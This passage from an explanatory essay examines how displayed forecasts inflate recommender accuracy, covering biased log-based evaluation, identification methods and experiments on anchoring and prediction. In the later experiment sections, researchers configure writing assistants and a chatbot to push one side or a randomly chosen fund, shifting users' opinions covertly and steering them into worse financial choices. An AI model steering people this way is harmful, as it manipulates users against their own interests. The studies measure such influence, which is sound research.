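Chen and colleagues compared the accuracy of a different recommender, MovieLens, with that of its users' own forecasts. MovieLens is a non-commercial site, run by a research lab at the University of Minnesota, where members rate films and see predictions of how they would rate other films. From March 2023 to May 2024, its homepage asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day later. These ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with the members' guesses and 0.34 with the site's predictions, on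 a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

The site's predictions were worst for the films it was most likely to recommend. For pairs of films from a member's top hundred, the site correctly predicted which one the member would rate higher 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss and 70 per cent for the member's own guesses. Accuracy across the whole catalogue hides this weakness, because it is easier to distinguish a member's likely favourites from films they would hate than to choose among the favourites.

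A rating given after watching a film is closer than a click to what someone wants on reflection, so checking predictions against ratings tests knowledge of what people want more directly than counting accepted recommendations does. MovieLens also displays its predictions next to films. Earlier experiments found that displayed predictions shift users' ratings towards them, which should have improved the site's accuracy score.

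The members' guesses could have been self-fulfilling too, since someone who has predicted four stars may be inclined to give four. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at 238 films that members had rated at least a month earlier but later said they hadn't seen. The new guesses correlated at 0.67 with the old ratings, and the guesses can't have influenced ratings that were made before them. A more serious limitation is that members went on to rate only about 2 per cent of the films they made guesses about, and people tend to watch what they expect to like.

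The researchers trained their own recommenders on up to 33 million ratings. Across the whole sample, these recommenders put 64 to 67 per cent of a member's pairs in the right order. The members themselves got 72 per cent right, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The study therefore does not show that machines are bad at learning taste.

### Why old data don't settle the matter

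Most researchers can't try out a recommender on live users, so they hide part of a log of past choices, train the model on the rest, and count how many of the hidden choices it predicts. As in a test with withheld forecasts, the new model has influenced nobody. But the people in the log were usually choosing under an earlier recommender, so the new model gets credit for predicting that recommender's effects.

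Suppose a service randomly chooses 90 viewers to see a thriller at the top of the screen and another ten to see a documentary there. Half of each group watch the film they are shown, so the log contains 45 viewings of the thriller and five of the documentary. A new model that always forecasts the thriller gets 90 per cent of these viewings right, although people were equally willing to watch either film.

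Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) gave an early description of this problem in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They argued that tests on such logs favour systems that resemble the one that produced the data, and that researchers can exaggerate a method's merits, deliberately or not, by picking a dataset that suits it. They simulated the behaviour that ends up in the logs, but not the tests themselves.

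Each experiment had 100 simulated users with fixed tastes, who chose one item at a time based on how much they expected to like it and how high it ranked on their list. Users picked the second item over the first only if they expected to value it about 1.7 times as much. When the recommenders retrained repeatedly, similar users' choices became more alike than they would have been under perfect recommendations, with no matching gain in how much users valued what they chose. Only a recommender that ordered items at random avoided this. An analyst with only the logs would have thought the users had more in common than they did.

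Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, ran similar simulations starting from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records, and varied how often users followed recommendations. At the end, users who followed recommendations more often could appear to have more varied habits. But when the researchers held that rate fixed and tracked users over time, each user's habits became less varied under every recommender they tried. Someone with data from a single date could therefore conclude that habits were becoming more varied when they were narrowing. Stored logs also don't show how people would react to a new model's recommendations, so *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) uses language models to simulate users.

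The most widely used test data in the field come from MovieLens, and *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (Fan, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes how members produce them. A new member first divides points among groups of films, and the site uses these points to suggest well-known films to rate. After 15 ratings, the site opens its full catalogue and continues to suggest films. Nearly half the members in the sample entered all their ratings within a single day, so they were mostly recording films they had already seen, in an order that depended on the site's pages. A model that predicts which film a member will rate next is therefore partly predicting which films MovieLens will show next. Fan and colleagues conclude that the data record interactions between users and MovieLens, and that good results on them may not carry over to a service where people are deciding what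 to watch or buy.

### Checking logs against better data

A service can reduce the bias by showing some items at random. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, compared rankings of recommenders from ordinary tests with rankings from data collected by showing items at random. They found that a very small group of items the old system had shown very often could cancel or reverse a pattern that held across most of the log. When they compared models separately on items the old system was more likely and less likely to show, agreement with the ranking from random data improved by 14 per cent on one dataset and 40 per cent on another.

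A common alternative is to weight each choice by the inverse of the probability that the old system would show that item. In the two-film example, the 45 thriller viewings count as 45/0.9 = 50 and the five documentary viewings as 5/0.1 = 50, which correctly shows that people liked both equally. The method needs accurate probabilities, and it can be unstable because a few viewings of a rarely shown film get very large weights. It also corrects only for which films the system showed. Half the viewers watched whichever film was at the top of the screen, and reweighting cannot show how many of them would have looked for it unprompted.

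Recommender systems can rank very differently on ordinary logs than on better data. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) ranked about a hundred versions of standard recommenders on ordinary logs, and again on much fuller records of what people liked. The study measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. For MovieLens, where the fuller records came from 51 members who said how interested they were in many films, agreement never exceeded 0.43. The model that ranked first on the fuller records ranked no higher than 23rd in any test on the logs.

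For KuaiRec, a dataset from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, the fuller records cover 1,411 people who saw nearly all of 3,327 videos. Agreement between model results on the ordinary log and on the fuller records ranged from −0.17 to −0.59, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Earlier recommendations may not be the main cause, because the tests also ignored the order of events and treated viewing time as a rating, and the researchers did not separate these effects. The results are good evidence that a log-based score can mislead, but much weaker evidence about why it does.

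In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used another dataset from the same app, which sometimes replaced a recommended video with a random one. They compared the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos under both conditions. People watched an average of 34 per cent of a video when the normal system served it and 13 per cent when it appeared at random. Part of this gap reflects the normal system's skill at sending videos to people who are likely to enjoy them, and part may be the effect of how and when it presents them. The data don't separate the two. The app still put the random videos in front of people, so the 13 per cent doesn't measure what they would have watched unprompted.

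The log was more accurate for the easier task of ranking categories of video. When Zhang and colleagues ranked them by how much people watched, seven of the top ten were the same in both conditions. A company could get a fair idea of which categories are popular from its ordinary log and still greatly overestimate how much people would watch without its selection.

### What a log can reveal about influence

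If a service's model is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same forecast for the same facts, the service cannot in general find *s* and *r* by using its own log to work out how choices vary with forecasts. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) proved this in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. Even if the log records the facts the service had about each viewer, the forecast it displayed and the viewer's choice, it never contains two viewers who are alike in those facts but saw different forecasts.

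Suppose a service forecasts each viewer's chance of choosing a documentary as *x*, the share of documentaries in that person's viewing last month, and always displays this forecast. In one world, forecasts have no effect and the chance of choosing a documentary is *x*. In another, the chance is 0.4*x* plus 0.6 times the forecast. Since the forecast equals *x*, this chance is also *x*, and the service's logs are identical in both worlds. But if the service raised the forecast from 50 per cent to 70 per cent for a viewer with an *x* of 50 per cent, that viewer's chance would stay at 50 per cent in the first world and rise to 62 per cent in the second.

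The service can tell these worlds apart by adding a little randomness to its forecasts. Suppose it adds or subtracts ten points at random, so that some viewers with an *x* of 50 per cent see a forecast of 60 and others see 40. If forecasts have no effect, half of each group will choose the film. In the other world, 56 per cent of the first group and 44 per cent of the second will, and a few hundred viewers per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that randomising forecasts identifies the effect of a forecast on a given kind of viewer if the service had some chance of showing that forecast to such viewers. To learn what viewers would choose unprompted, the service must therefore sometimes show no forecast.

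A service that randomises its recommendations has to decide how much randomness to use and where. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how to set the probabilities of recommendations so that the log allows the most precise estimates of how other systems would perform. Randomising is sometimes unacceptable, for example when a bank would have to assign interest rates partly at random to learn how its forecasts of default affect repayment.

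Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found two exceptions for deterministic models, both requiring assumptions about how people behave. One applies if the model is more complicated than people's own tendencies. Suppose that, without forecasts, the chance of choosing the film would rise in a straight line with *x*. If the forecast follows a curve, a matching curve in people's choices must come from the forecast. The other applies if the forecast has only a few possible values, such as "will watch" and "won't watch". Viewers just above and just below the cutoff between two values are almost the same, so a sudden jump in their choices there suggests that the forecast influenced them. Without further assumptions, that comparison gives the effect only for viewers near the cutoff.

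They also tested this on census data with artificial effects of forecasts added. With a deterministic model and neither exception, including the forecast as an input made predictions about a new model worse than leaving it out. With randomness or either exception, including it made the predictions reliable.

Changes in the outside world can also help. In *Causal Inference out of Control*, Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) considered a platform that updates its recommendations every week in response to what people watch. If the price of Bitcoin jumps, people watch more videos about cryptocurrency for reasons unrelated to the platform, and the platform changes its recommendations the next week. They proved that such shocks can reveal the effect of the recommendations even if the platform never randomises. Shocks in two successive periods are enough, but a shock in only one generally isn't.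 The proof assumes that only the most recent period matters directly, which is doubtful for tastes that develop over years.

All of these methods need a record of both what the system forecast or recommended and what people chose, but public datasets rarely include both. As of February 2026, Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no study that had built a real-world dataset by deploying different models and recording how people responded to each. Researchers in the field mostly test their methods on simulated responses, using formulas they write themselves.

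## How being shown a forecast or suggestion changes a choice

An experimenter can randomly assign who sees a forecast and which forecast they see. Comparing the choices of people who saw different forecasts, or none, then shows how many followed a forecast and how many turned away from it, which an ordinary log cannot show. Such experiments also help explain why people respond as they do.

### A displayed answer as a starting point

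In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether an array of 12 faces was more happy or more sad overall. They then saw an AI algorithm's answer and could change their own. Over 300 trials, they changed their answer 32.7 per cent of the time when the algorithm's answer differed from theirs and 0.3 per cent when it matched.

Participants gave their own answers before they saw the algorithm's, so the researchers knew every unprompted answer. In the accuracy formula, *s*, the rate of switching to the forecast, was about 0.33, and *r*, the rate of turning away from it, was almost zero. At those rates, an algorithm that agreed with only half of people's first answers would agree with about 66 per cent of their final ones.

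People may misjudge a picture, so they have good reason to consider a second opinion, although this algorithm was biased and working with it made participants more biased. Displayed predictions also influence people's judgements of how much they enjoyed a film, which an algorithm has less claim to correct. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) cites experiments by Adomavicius and colleagues in which showing consumers a predicted rating biased the rating they later gave. The same group also found that recommendations changed how much people were willing to pay for a product.

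Psychologists call this pull towards a number anchoring, and they explain it in two main ways. One is that people start from the number and adjust too little. The other, which Bauer and Gill describe as the leading view, is that the number brings to mind evidence that fits it. A viewer who sees a prediction of four stars might remember the film's best scenes and sincerely conclude that it deserved four. The prediction's measured accuracy rises in both cases, but the viewer's opinion of the film changes only in the second.

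### A score as a sign of what others expect

Bauer and Gill's own experiment tested predictions about how people would treat someone else. It used a game in which an investor has 10 units of money, each worth ten US cents, and can keep them or hand them to a borrower. If the investor hands them over, the sum triples, and the borrower can return any amount from 0 to 30 units. All 566 participants played the borrower. A machine-learning model used their questionnaire answers to predict whether they would return more than 10 units, which would give the investor a profit.

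Before learning the model's prediction, participants stated how much they would return under each of the two possible predictions, so everyone responded to one that suited them and one that did not. Some participants learned that the investor had seen the prediction before deciding to invest, and others learned that the investor had not. For comparison, some groups received predictions from a rule based on the judgements of human experts, and one group played without a prediction. The table gives the average number of units returned.

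| What the borrower learned | Predicted to return more than 10 | Predicted to return 10 or less |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 12.15 | 12.15 |
| Algorithm's prediction, unseen by investor | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Algorithm's prediction, seen by investor | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Experts' prediction, unseen by investor | 13.58 | 10.74 |
| Experts' prediction, seen by investor | 13.77 | 12.03 |

Borrowers moved towards the algorithm's prediction even when they knew the investor had not seen it. Bauer and Gill attribute this to anchoring, in which the prediction serves as a reference point for what people consider acceptable. Borrowers who received no prediction thought the investor expected about 12.6 units back, while those privately shown a prediction that they would return little thought the investor expected 9.1. When the researchers controlled for these beliefs, the effect of the predictions on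 repayments almost disappeared. However, borrowers reported their beliefs after choosing a repayment, so some may have adjusted the belief to justify the choice.

An unfavourable algorithmic prediction had a larger effect if the investor had seen it and invested anyway. Borrowers then thought the investor expected only 5.8 units. Bauer and Gill suggest that borrowers could excuse themselves by thinking that an investor who ignored such a warning did not care much about the money. When the same warning came from human experts, borrowers thought the investor expected similarly little but still returned 12.03 units. They may have seen investing against experts' advice as an act of trust that deserved a reward.

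Predictions changed repayments mainly when they were wrong about the borrower. Bauer and Gill used a separate survey question to classify borrowers as inclined to repay generously or not. Generous borrowers returned 13.7 units without a prediction and 9.5 when the investor had seen an algorithm's prediction of a low repayment. Less generous borrowers returned 9.4 units without a prediction and 12.5 when the prediction was favourable. Predictions that matched a borrower's type had no significant effect.

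This pattern made the algorithm 19.4 per cent more accurate, in relative terms, among borrowers who knew that the investor had seen its prediction than among borrowers who received no prediction. The model was the same for both groups, so the gain was self-produced accuracy. The size of the effect may depend on the method, because asking people to respond to two opposite predictions side by side could encourage them to give different answers.

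### Believing that a prediction exists

A forecast can also change a choice before the person knows what was predicted. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) showed this across four studies with 1,305 participants. The studies were based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

In one experiment, players could take both Box A and Box B or only Box B. Box A contained one dollar. The researchers told players that an AI system had already predicted their choice. Box B contained three dollars if the system had predicted that they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Players did not know the prediction, but they knew that nothing they did could change the contents.

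| Player's choice | AI predicted only Box B | AI predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |

In each column, taking both boxes pays a dollar more. Someone who reasons causally, considering only what their action can bring about, will therefore take both. Someone who reasons evidentially treats their own choice as a clue to what the AI predicted. If the AI predicts people well, those who take only Box B will usually get three dollars, and those who take both will usually get one.

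Study 1 compared this set-up with one in which a random wheel filled Box B. With the AI, 41 of 100 participants took only Box B and gave up the sure dollar, compared with 26 of 100 with the wheel. Study 2 repeated the comparison with 601 people. About 15 per cent gave up the dollar when a random device filled Box B, compared with 42 to 45 per cent when an AI did. Some of the AI group first chatted with a language model that the researchers had instructed to make people feel understood and predicted, but the chat made no significant difference.

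The AI in these studies made no real predictions. In Study 1, for example, the researchers programmed it to predict "only Box B" for everyone. Participants did not see a prediction before they chose, so believing that a predictor existed was enough to change their choices. Across the two studies, about 43 per cent of people in the AI groups gave up a dollar. How much this lowers average earnings depends on what the AI predicts. The drop would be 10.7 per cent if Box B were always full and 42.9 per cent if it were always empty.

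Their reason for doing so is less clear. If the AI is right with probability *p*, an evidential reasoner expects 3*p* dollars from taking only Box B and 4 − 3*p* from taking both, so taking only Box B earns more on average only if *p* is above two thirds. Participants in Study 2 put the AI's accuracy at 62 to 63 per cent on average, just below that threshold, and those who took one box gave similar estimates to those who took both. Naito and Shirado conclude that the two groups differed in whether they treated their own choice as evidence of the AI's prediction, rather than in how accurate they thought the AI was.

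Some participants' explanations do not fit this account. Several said they took only Box B because they thought the AI would expect them to play it safe and take both. They were trying to outwit the AI but had misunderstood how the game paid, since Box B would have been empty if the AI had expected them to take both. Everyone had passed a comprehension check, so the check did not catch this misunderstanding. The evidence is therefore stronger for how many people gave up a dollar than for why they did.

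Study 3 asked 303 people about imagined situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer the participant a job, based on a prediction of whether they will interview elsewhere. The participant must now accept or decline an interview with another firm. Across three such situations, people gave up the extra option, such as the other interview, in 10.6 per cent of cases without a prediction, 26.7 per cent when an AI had made one, and 36.6 per cent when human experts had. People therefore respond to predictors in general, not just to AI.

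### When a fixed prediction becomes more accurate

In Study 4, 201 people played the box game for five rounds and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. It always predicted "only Box B" for one group and "both boxes" for the other. Participants did not know that the predictions were fixed. Across both groups, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7 per cent to 59.2 per cent over the five rounds, even though the AI's predictions stayed the same. Someone who saw only those scores might think the AI had become better at predicting the players' choices.

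The rise, which Naito and Shirado describe as a self-fulfilling prophecy, came from the group for whom the AI always predicted "both boxes". By the last round, 30.6 per cent of that group took Box B alone, so the prediction was right for the other 69.4 per cent. In the other group, the share taking Box B alone showed no clear trend.

The change may have happened simply because people learned which choice earned money. In the first of these groups, Box B was always empty, so taking it alone earned nothing, while taking both boxes earned a dollar. The study had no group that played five rounds with a random device, so it can't show how much of the change depended on people's belief that an AI was predicting their choices.

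The random-device groups in Study 2 provide a rough measure of unprompted choice. About 85 per cent of those people took both boxes, so a prediction of "both boxes" would have been right about 85 per cent of the time with no predictor in the game. In Study 4 it was right only 69 per cent of the time, even in the last round. The presence of an AI apparently made that prediction less accurate and the opposite prediction more accurate. About 15 per cent of people took only Box B with a random device, compared with about 49 per cent in the last round of Study 4. The overall score combines these two effects, so it doesn't show either of them separately.

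### Resisting a forecast

People may sometimes want to prove a forecast wrong. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes*, give a simple model of why, in which people value the belief that they have free will. If a forecast names exactly what someone was about to do, doing it suggests that they are predictable. If they choose something slightly different, they give up a little of what they wanted but protect the belief.

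Gorny and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment by Hannah and colleagues in which participants chose between pairs of card designs after hearing that a personality test had predicted their choices. They went against the predictions more often if told the test was moderately or highly accurate than if told its accuracy was low. However, the predictions were hypothetical, and participants earned the same whatever they chose.

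Gorny and colleagues gave 754 participants 200 points each, worth £2, and had them decide how many to send to an anonymous stranger. A model trained on about 15,700 decisions from earlier experiments used facts such as age, education and income to predict whether each participant would send 0 to 50 points, 51 to 100, or 101 to 200. One group saw the prediction before deciding, in the form "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points". Another group knew that the model existed but received no prediction.

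The researchers expected people to move out of the predicted range, but found no significant shift. Average gifts did fall, from 35.8 per cent of the points without a prediction to 31.5 per cent with one. Among people whose gifts were inside the predicted range, those who saw the prediction gave about 5 percentage points less. This last comparison calls for caution because the prediction may have affected who ended up inside the range.

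Participants also completed a questionnaire on how prone they were to reactance. Seeing the prediction pushed gifts about 3.6 percentage points further below the predicted range among those who scored above the median. It had no significant effect on the rest. An average over all participants can therefore hide a group that resists. But this comparison was one of several exploratory analyses, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

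Results from another group in the experiment cast doubt on reactance as the explanation. Some people in this group read that a human expert had found the tool unhelpful and had decided that they would not receive a prediction. They gave only about 29 per cent of their points, less than any other group, although they had no forecast to resist. Gorny and colleagues suggest that they were responding to what felt like unkind treatment. People resisting a forecast could also have given more than predicted, yet average giving only fell. The results are therefore stronger evidence that predictions can reduce generosity than that people were defending their freedom.

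Bauer and Gill's borrowers moved towards their predictions, while Gorny and colleagues' givers mostly stayed within their predicted ranges. The predictions may account for part of the difference. Bauer and Gill recorded how every borrower responded to a wrong prediction, and the wrong predictions were the ones that changed behaviour. Gorny and colleagues showed people only the model's actual prediction, and the ranges were so wide that many people could give what they were inclined to give and still confirm it. The borrowers could also read a prediction as a sign of what their investor expected from them, whereas the stranger in the giving game had made no earlier decision for the giver to respond to.

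### Suggested sentences

A writing assistant that offers to complete a sentence is forecasting what the writer will say next. If the writer accepts the suggestion, the forecast comes true at once, and the product's designers can count it as a success.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue one side. Another 500 people judged the posts and found that the assistant had affected the opinions in them. A survey afterwards showed that the writers' own opinions had also shifted.

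Two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in all, examined the change in opinion more closely (described in Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote without help, some received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words at a time, all favouring the tests, and others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing alone. On a five-point scale, opinions in the autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those of people who wrote without help. The list had a smaller effect, so the arguments alone do not seem to account for the change.

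About 30 per cent of the writers who received suggestions accepted none of them, but their opinions shifted too. Counting only accepted suggestions would have missed this influence. A forecast can therefore affect people's choices even when they don't visibly follow it.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with biased suggestions moved from their earlier position towards the AI's, while those who wrote without suggestions did not move. Most people who saw biased suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it immediately afterwards reduced the shift.

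Williams-Ceci offered several possible explanations. People may have changed their stated opinion to match what they had just written, or inferred their opinion from reading their own essay. The suggestions may also have kept one side's arguments fresh in their minds. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters because a writer who has just encountered a good argument has a better reason to change their mind than one who is only trying to be consistent.

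Mor Naaman, who worked on all these experiments, called the influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. But the researchers had told the assistant which side to take. An ordinary assistant mostly tries to guess what the writer was going to say, and a guess that agrees with the writer gives them little reason to change their mind. The experiments measured how much a slanted assistant can shift opinions in one sitting, not how slanted everyday assistants are.

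### Chatbots that recommend a product

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) used a choice in which one option was always better, so the effect of a suggestion could be judged against a correct answer, which isn't possible with opinions about the death penalty. Participants decided how much to invest in each of six periods, then picked one of two funds that tracked the same invented share index. One fund charged 2 units for each purchase and 9 per cent of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3 per cent.

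Which fund is better depends only on the amount invested. Before any growth, 45 units are worth 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 after the first fund's fees and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 after the second's. For 100 units, the figures are 89.2 and 91.2, so the second fund is better. The two funds are equal at about 67 units. Growth multiplies both amounts equally, so the index's performance doesn't change which fund is better.

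Some participants discussed the choice with a chatbot based on the language model GPT-5 mini, which promoted a randomly selected fund. When the researchers asked the chatbot neutrally which fund was better, it answered correctly 99 per cent of the time. For other participants, the chatbot appeared as a service of their bank, and they knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice. A further group took advice from another participant, who earned a commission if the person they advised picked a particular fund. The final column below is the average of the share who chose the promoted fund when it was better and the share who chose it when it was worse.

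| Adviser | Chose the better fund when adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when adviser promoted the other | Chose the promoted fund, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 76% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 77% |
| Human participant | 80.1% | 48.8% | 66% |

Without advice, 63.7 per cent chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by more than 23 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29 when it promoted the worse one. Knowing that the bank had a financial interest made no detectable difference. Recruits who said they worked as financial advisers came closer to the chatbot than other human advisers did, but did not match it.

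The last column shows how a company's chatbot would score if the company measured how often customers took the recommended product. These recommendations were drawn at random, like those of the coin-flipper whom people follow, so they used no information about what anyone would choose. Without advice, a random pick would match half of people's choices, so about 26 of the neutral chatbot's 76 points were accuracy that the recommendations themselves produced.

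The results also support the view that influence can be useful information. If nobody turned away from the fund that the neutral chatbot promoted, then about 65 per cent of the people who would have picked the worse fund switched when it promoted the better one, while only about 46 per cent of those who would have picked the better fund switched when it promoted the worse one. People were more likely to follow good advice than bad, so they were not simply obeying. But they told the two apart so poorly that the chatbot's instructions largely determined whether it helped or harmed them.

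### Stakes, duration and forecasting skill

In all of these experiments, participants had little to lose. In the fund study, given the fees and average growth, picking the worse fund cost an investor at most about nine pence on average. Someone choosing a pension might check the fees more carefully, or might rely more on an adviser because the decision is daunting, and we can't tell which from these experiments. Naito and Shirado's third study used a story about a more serious decision, whether to accept a job interview, but participants who turned it down did not lose a real interview.

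Most of the experiments also lasted a single session. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions soon after people had finished writing, so the shift might have faded within a week. Brief experiments can also miss influence that builds up slowly, as in the documentary example with memory. But people who use a recommender every day may notice its mistakes and learn to ignore it, and five rounds of the box game are too few to show whether that happens.

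The experiments are also weakest in forecasting skill, which is presumably the main strength of commercial recommenders. Naito and Shirado's AI made no predictions, and the chatbot promoted a randomly chosen fund. Gorny and colleagues correctly told participants that their model was 85 per cent more accurate than a random guess, since it was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for a random guess among three ranges. But about 70 per cent of the gifts in the model's data fell in the middle range, so always predicting that range would have been more accurate.

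Both teams expect a better forecaster to have more influence. Naito and Shirado reason that people will trust a predictor more if it has a proven record, and Gorny and colleagues reason that more accurate and precise forecasts would feel more intrusive. But a better forecaster also gets fewer people wrong, so fewer people can switch to match its forecast. Suppose a third of the people whom a forecast gets wrong switch to it, about the rate in the faces task, and nobody switches away from a correct forecast. Influence then adds about 17 percentage points to the score of a forecaster that gets half of unprompted choices right, but only about 3 points to the score of one that gets 90 per cent right. If the better forecaster's reputation doubled the rate of switching, it would still gain less than 7 points.

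That calculation assumes people are equally easy to sway wherever the forecast is wrong. A skilled recommender's mistakes are more likely to be near misses, such as a film the viewer would have ranked second. Viewers may need little persuasion to switch to their second choice, and they lose less by switching. Experiments that assign recommendations at random rarely produce near misses, so they may understate how often people follow a good recommender's mistakes and overstate how much harm those mistakes do.

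## Choosing a baseline for what a person wants independently

The researchers in the faces experiment had a record of every unprompted answer, but a streaming service doesn't, so anyone judging its forecasts must first decide what to compare them with. Candidates include what the person would choose unprompted, what they said they expected to choose before seeing a forecast, what they would choose if they were well informed, and whether they approve of their choice afterwards.

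The same forecasts can be judged quite differently depending on the baseline. In the earlier example, a service forecast that each of 100 viewers would watch a film, and 60 did. Thirty-five would have watched it unprompted, and 45 would have wanted to watch it on reflection. Suppose also that 40 had said beforehand that they expected to enjoy it, and that 54 of the 60 who watched it were glad they had.

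| Baseline | What someone would need to know | Viewers who match the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted choice | Who would have watched if the service had withheld its forecast | 35 of 100 |
| Prior expectation | Who expected to enjoy the film before seeing a forecast | 40 of 100 |
| Well-informed choice | Who would choose the film if they knew enough about it and the alternatives | 45 of 100 |
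| Approval afterwards | Who watched the film and was glad | 54 of 60 |

A company that could choose its own baseline would choose approval, because its forecasts look 90 per cent right by that measure. That figure leaves out the 40 people who ignored the recommendation, because they did not see the film and so cannot say whether they enjoyed it.

### No display is neutral

The unprompted choice is the natural baseline for self-produced accuracy, because the forecast is the only difference between it and the choice the service observes. A service can also measure it by withholding the forecast and recording what the viewer chooses, without any theory of how the viewer decides. This method does not show whether the choice was a good one.

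Critics can object that withholding a forecast only replaces one influence with another. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and they justified their choices with differences that did not exist. A catalogue without recommendations still lists its items in some order, so its layout affects choices too.

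The objection is sound, but it rules out only a choice that is independent of everything. Testing a forecaster requires much less, only a choice that is independent of that forecaster. Whoever runs the test must then specify what people see instead of the forecast. Suppose 60 of the 100 viewers watch the film when it is recommended, 35 when the page lists films by release date, 50 when it lists them by popularity, and 20 when they have to search by title. The recommendation then added 25, 10 or 40 viewers, depending on the alternative. All three figures are correct, but each is incomplete unless the company quoting it names the alternative.

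Showing the films in random order is one way to avoid favouring any of them. If Nisbett and Wilson had shuffled the stockings for each person, people would still have favoured the right-hand side, but each pair would have been there equally often, so people would have chosen the four pairs about equally often. However, few services would replace their recommender with a shuffled catalogue, so random order is a better baseline for comparing films than for predicting what would happen without the recommender.

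Withholding tonight's forecast also doesn't remove the effects of earlier ones. In the documentary example with memory, the share of viewers fell back only gradually after the service withdrew its forecast. Someone who has used a service for ten years has tastes that the service may have helped form, and their unprompted choice is independent only of the forecast they would have seen tonight.

### Preferences that people construct as they choose

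A more radical objection is that people often have no prior preference for a forecaster to know. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued for this view in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), a review of experiments in which people's preferences depended on how researchers asked about them.

In one experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered two bets. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet was worth nine chips on average. When gamblers had to choose, about half took each bet. But when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88 per cent put a higher price on the riskier one, as did 87 per cent of those who had just chosen the safer one.

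Slovic's explanation is that people use different methods for the two tasks. They mostly weigh the chances of winning and losing when they choose, but when they name a price, they start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the odds. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding with experiments that addressed 13 possible flaws, but the reversals persisted. One possible flaw was that psychologists had run the earlier studies and might have made participants behave oddly.

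If choosing and pricing reveal preferences equally well, there is no fact about which bet these gamblers really preferred. Lichtenstein and Slovic later edited a book, also called *The Construction of Preference*, on evidence that people form many preferences while answering. With Robin Gregory, they had compared designers of surveys about environmental values to architects, who build something, rather than archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. On this view, someone who opens a streaming service with nothing in mind has no preference between two unfamiliar films until the service shows them.

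The unprompted choice still works as a baseline under this objection because it does not depend on a stored want. Someone who decides on the spot will do so with or without a forecast, and researchers can compare how often people pick each film in the two cases. If the objection is right, there is more reason to suspect that influence contributed to a high score on shown forecasts. Suppose, as an extreme case, that viewers pick between two films as if by tossing a coin when the page opens. No forecaster could then get more than about 50 per cent of withheld forecasts right in the long run, so if one scored 80 per cent on shown forecasts, influence would have to account for the other 30 points.

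Constructed choices usually follow patterns, though. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted the reversals before they observed them, because they understood how people set prices. A forecaster could likewise learn how viewers respond to a page and predict their choices accurately without influencing them, yet know nothing about them that would still hold if the page changed. So if withheld forecasts are accurate, their accuracy does not come from influencing viewers, but the forecaster may still not have found a lasting preference.

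Other evidence suggests that many preferences last. Slovic's claim covers decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as choosing a job or a surgical treatment. Even reversals between bets disappeared in two studies of markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. In experiments by Dan Simon and colleagues (2008), people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision but had returned to their starting point a week later, and in one experiment within 15 minutes. That return would be hard to explain if preferences existed only in the moment of choice.

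Chen and colleagues found 1,444 cases in which MovieLens members had rated the same film twice, usually years apart. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.86 and were identical 49 per cent of the time. Some members may have remembered their first rating. People's opinions of films they have seen are probably also more settled than their wishes about what to watch tonight, so these ratings are better evidence that people's tastes are stable than that their plans are.

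### What people expect before they see a forecast

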